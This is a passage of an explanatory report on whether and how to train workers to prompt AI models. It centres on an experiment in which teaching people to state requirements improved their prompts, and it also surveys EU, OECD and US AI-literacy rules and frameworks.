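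Education could also contribute. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year for each year since the user signed up, which is too fast for most people to have learned it from a chatbot. In an earlier report, Anthropic found that Claude's responses tended to match the education level of the prompt. Better-educated users may therefore get more sophisticated replies largely regardless of practice. Following the same people from their first week, including those who later left, would separate these explanations.

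### Teaching people to say what they want

An experiment can test whether teaching improves the skill, whatever it consists of. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) taught people to state requirements, the conditions a result has to meet. They recruited 32 people in the United States with little or no background in language technology and removed two who lost interest during the session, leaving 15 in each of two randomly assigned groups.

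Before and after the training, everyone wrote prompts to reproduce two existing programs from examples of what the programs did. One was a game with unusual rules, such as a version of noughts and crosses that crossed out the winning squares. The other was an assistant for planning trips or outlining articles. Ma and colleagues scored each prompt by averaging the share of the program's requirements that it stated correctly and the share of the program's features that appeared when GPT-4o followed it.

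Both groups trained for 40 minutes on two other programs, a version of Tetris and an email proofreader. The first group described what each program had to do instead of writing prompts, and a chatbot tutor compared their description with a list of the correct requirements. If a learner gave the board the wrong dimensions, the tutor told them to check them again. If they wrote only that keys should move the pieces, they might see a game in which pieces could move upwards, because they hadn't ruled that out. Once they got a requirement right, they saw how an expert had written it.

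The second group learned the usual way, by watching a 20-minute video on clear instructions, personas, formats and examples and then practising on the same two programs with ChatGPT.

| | Requirement training | Video and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| Average score after | 40.9% | 25.5% |
| Gain | 19 points | 1 point |
| Gain if software rewrote the final prompts | – | 7 points |
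| Gain if o3-mini ran the prompts instead of GPT-4o | 23 points | 2 points |
| Changed a requirement when revising a prompt | 8 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Nineteen points is a very large effect for 40 minutes, about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the trained group's first scores. Most of it came from omitting fewer requirements. The trained group left out 3.2 per person at the end, down from 5.6, but the number they stated wrongly rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Omissions also did more damage than errors, because GPT-4o could often correct a wrong requirement but seldom filled in a missing one.

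A popular program for improving prompts didn't close the gap. It added some requirements that people had forgotten, such as a message for a tied game, but it didn't add the rule about crossing out the winning squares to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it. It also changed a list labelled A, B, C into a numbered one for four of the five people who had asked for letters.

The experiment doesn't show why the training worked. The first group practised stating requirements and also had a tutor with an answer key, whose feedback was right about 89% of the time. The second group had neither. Equally precise feedback on ordinary prompts might have helped just as much. The first group also spent longer on the final test, 19 minutes against 14, so some of them may have tried harder.

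The final test came right after the training and closely resembled it, and nobody checked whether people still had the skill a month later. The requirements were all visible in the examples, whereas a clerk has to know about the rule for business accounts before she can put it in a prompt. Even after training, the average score was 41% and the best was 63%.

### Does the training last when the model changes?

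Ma and colleagues partly addressed this by running the same prompts on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The trained group's advantage grew slightly because the newer model followed stated requirements more closely. This suggests that a clear list of requirements stays useful as models improve. Advice about technique, such as putting worked examples into every prompt, has held up less well.

But running old prompts on a new model tests only the prompts, not whether the people who wrote them will adjust when a later model handles different things by default. Most office workers now use models well ahead of both of these, and those models may fill in more of what people leave out. If so, the trained group would lose some of its advantage on common requirements but keep it on unusual ones.

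### Courses, feedback and shared prompts

The group that watched the video improved by less than one point, even though they also had time to practise, which should caution anyone planning a short course. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which novice programmers may not have improved at prompting in 75 minutes, even with test cases and the generated code to learn from. The prompting guidance at Boston Consulting Group didn't help the consultants choose the right brand either.

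Ma and colleagues suggest that practice alone fails because beginners' prompts are too poor to produce useful feedback. If a prompt omits three quarters of what the program has to do, the result is wrong in so many ways that the learner can't tell what to fix. Several people in the video group concluded that ChatGPT was unpredictable.

These results don't show that courses never work, because small trials miss moderate gains. Suppose the energy company trains 20 of its 40 clerks, chosen at random, and compares how many usable letters each clerk gets. If clerks normally differ with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the company has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if training raises the share of usable letters by about 13 points. To detect a 5-point gain as reliably, it would need about 280 clerks in total. It should also assign whole teams rather than individual clerks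 to the training, because trained clerks will share useful prompts with untrained colleagues on their team.

A company may not need to teach prompt-writing for letters it sends every day. In Ma and colleagues' pilot tests, experts got full marks and novices averaged 28% on the same tasks. A clerk who borrows an expert's prompt therefore starts well ahead of one who has had 40 minutes of training, but still has to notice when a complaint doesn't fit the prompt.

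Feedback seems more useful for those unusual complaints. It takes more work to prepare than a video, because someone has to write down the right answers first. The company could use its approved replies to past complaints as those answers. A clerk would list what the reply to an old complaint had to contain, then see what an experienced colleague had included.

### What does a certificate prove?

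Recruiters in Stephany and colleagues' experiment favoured applicants with AI skills on their CVs, with or without a certificate. How well a certificate indicates ability depends on the test behind it. A certificate for completing the 20-minute video would have gone to people who had barely improved.

A proper test has to be fairly long. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about how individuals rank, because each participant answered so few questions. Someone who succeeds on 70% of tasks in the long run will often score 55% or 85% on a test of nine. Measuring that person's success rate to within about 10 points takes roughly 80 tasks. Few courses would set that many full letters, though shorter exercises in finding errors would help. The test also has to change with the models, or it will certify that people can do things the software now does without being asked.

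### What do official frameworks expect?

The EU AI Act has required organisations that supply or use AI systems to address their staff's AI literacy since February 2025. Article 4 originally required them to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level", but barely explained what that meant, according to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025).

The EU has since softened the rule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires measures that "support the development of AI literacy" among staff, partly because lawmakers thought the old duty was a burden on small firms. The change took effect on 27 July, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Employers no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). An energy company in the EU would still have to support its clerks'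 AI literacy, but the law wouldn't require each of them to pass a test.

The Act defines AI literacy as the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. That leaves employers to decide whether AI literacy includes writing prompts. The duty also covers freelancers. A 9am.works post points out that someone who drafts a client's proposal with an AI assistant counts as a user of AI under the Act, with or without staff.

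Two other frameworks are more specific about skills. On 18 June 2026, the OECD and the European Commission published one for primary and secondary schools. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists its four parts as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The definition of AI literacy includes judging outputs, according to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools*. Under managing AI, the 2025 draft also expected students to give a system specific instructions, context and criteria for judging the result, which is close to what Ma and colleagues taught.

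The US Department of Labor issued voluntary guidance for workers in February 2026. Two of the guidance's five areas are directing AI effectively and evaluating its outputs.

Separate groups chose the same two activities, which is encouraging, but agreement among experts isn't evidence that teaching them works. The OECD and European Commission's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the school framework was developed with feedback from over 2,000 people in more than 100 countries. Consultation on that scale shows what teachers and officials consider important, but not whether students who master the list get better results from AI than those who don't.

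PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, may provide some evidence. It will test media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). If students' AI scores closely follow their reading scores, that would suggest the AI questions mostly measure reading.

### Who gets trained?

In a Pew Research Center survey in late 2024, about half of US workers had taken a class or had extra training in the past year, and about a quarter of those, or roughly one worker in eight overall, said some of it concerned AI. More workers have probably had AI training since, but so many employees now use AI at work that many must have started without a course.

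Employers control access to most workplace training, which leaves out people who have no employer. Freelancers who use an AI assistant have a duty under EU law but must pay for the course themselves. The new regulation calls for the Commission and national governments to offer training and information, which matters most to freelancers and small firms.

Language can be a barrier even when the training is free. Eighteen of the 30 people in Ma and colleagues' experiment were not native English speakers, and the researchers observed that these participants found the 40-minute session difficult. A company with clerks from many countries could let them practise in the language they know best, as long as the model handles it well.

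### Prompting, or the subject?

Critics of prompting courses argue that the material dates too quickly, and that employers should teach subject knowledge, clear writing and reasoning instead. Ma and colleagues agree about tricks such as choosing a persona, the wording or the order of a prompt. They think software should handle these, because the best choices differ from model to model, while people concentrate on what they want. For example, a clerk's requirements for a refund letter stay much the same whichever model writes it.

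Knowing the subject helps people state requirements and check drafts, but they may still leave out much of what they know. Ma and colleagues deliberately chose programs that needed no special expertise and showed people examples of everything the programs did. At the start, people still stated so little of it that their average scores were below 25%. Experts may be especially likely to leave out rules they have followed for years without thinking about them. Riedl and Weidmann's results also suggest that ability in a subject matters less, but still matters, when people have AI.

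Some instruction about the tool itself is worth giving even if it goes out of date. Clerks need to know whether the model has access to the payment record, which data they may paste into it, and whether it can send a letter without their approval. A page of notes can cover this, and the company can update it when the tool changes.

For the rest, the company can teach the refund policy and prompting together. New clerks can write down what a good reply to a difficult complaint must contain, then compare their lists with an experienced clerk's. This teaches them the policy while they practise the part of prompting that is least likely to go out of date. They can then use the same list to check the AI's draft.
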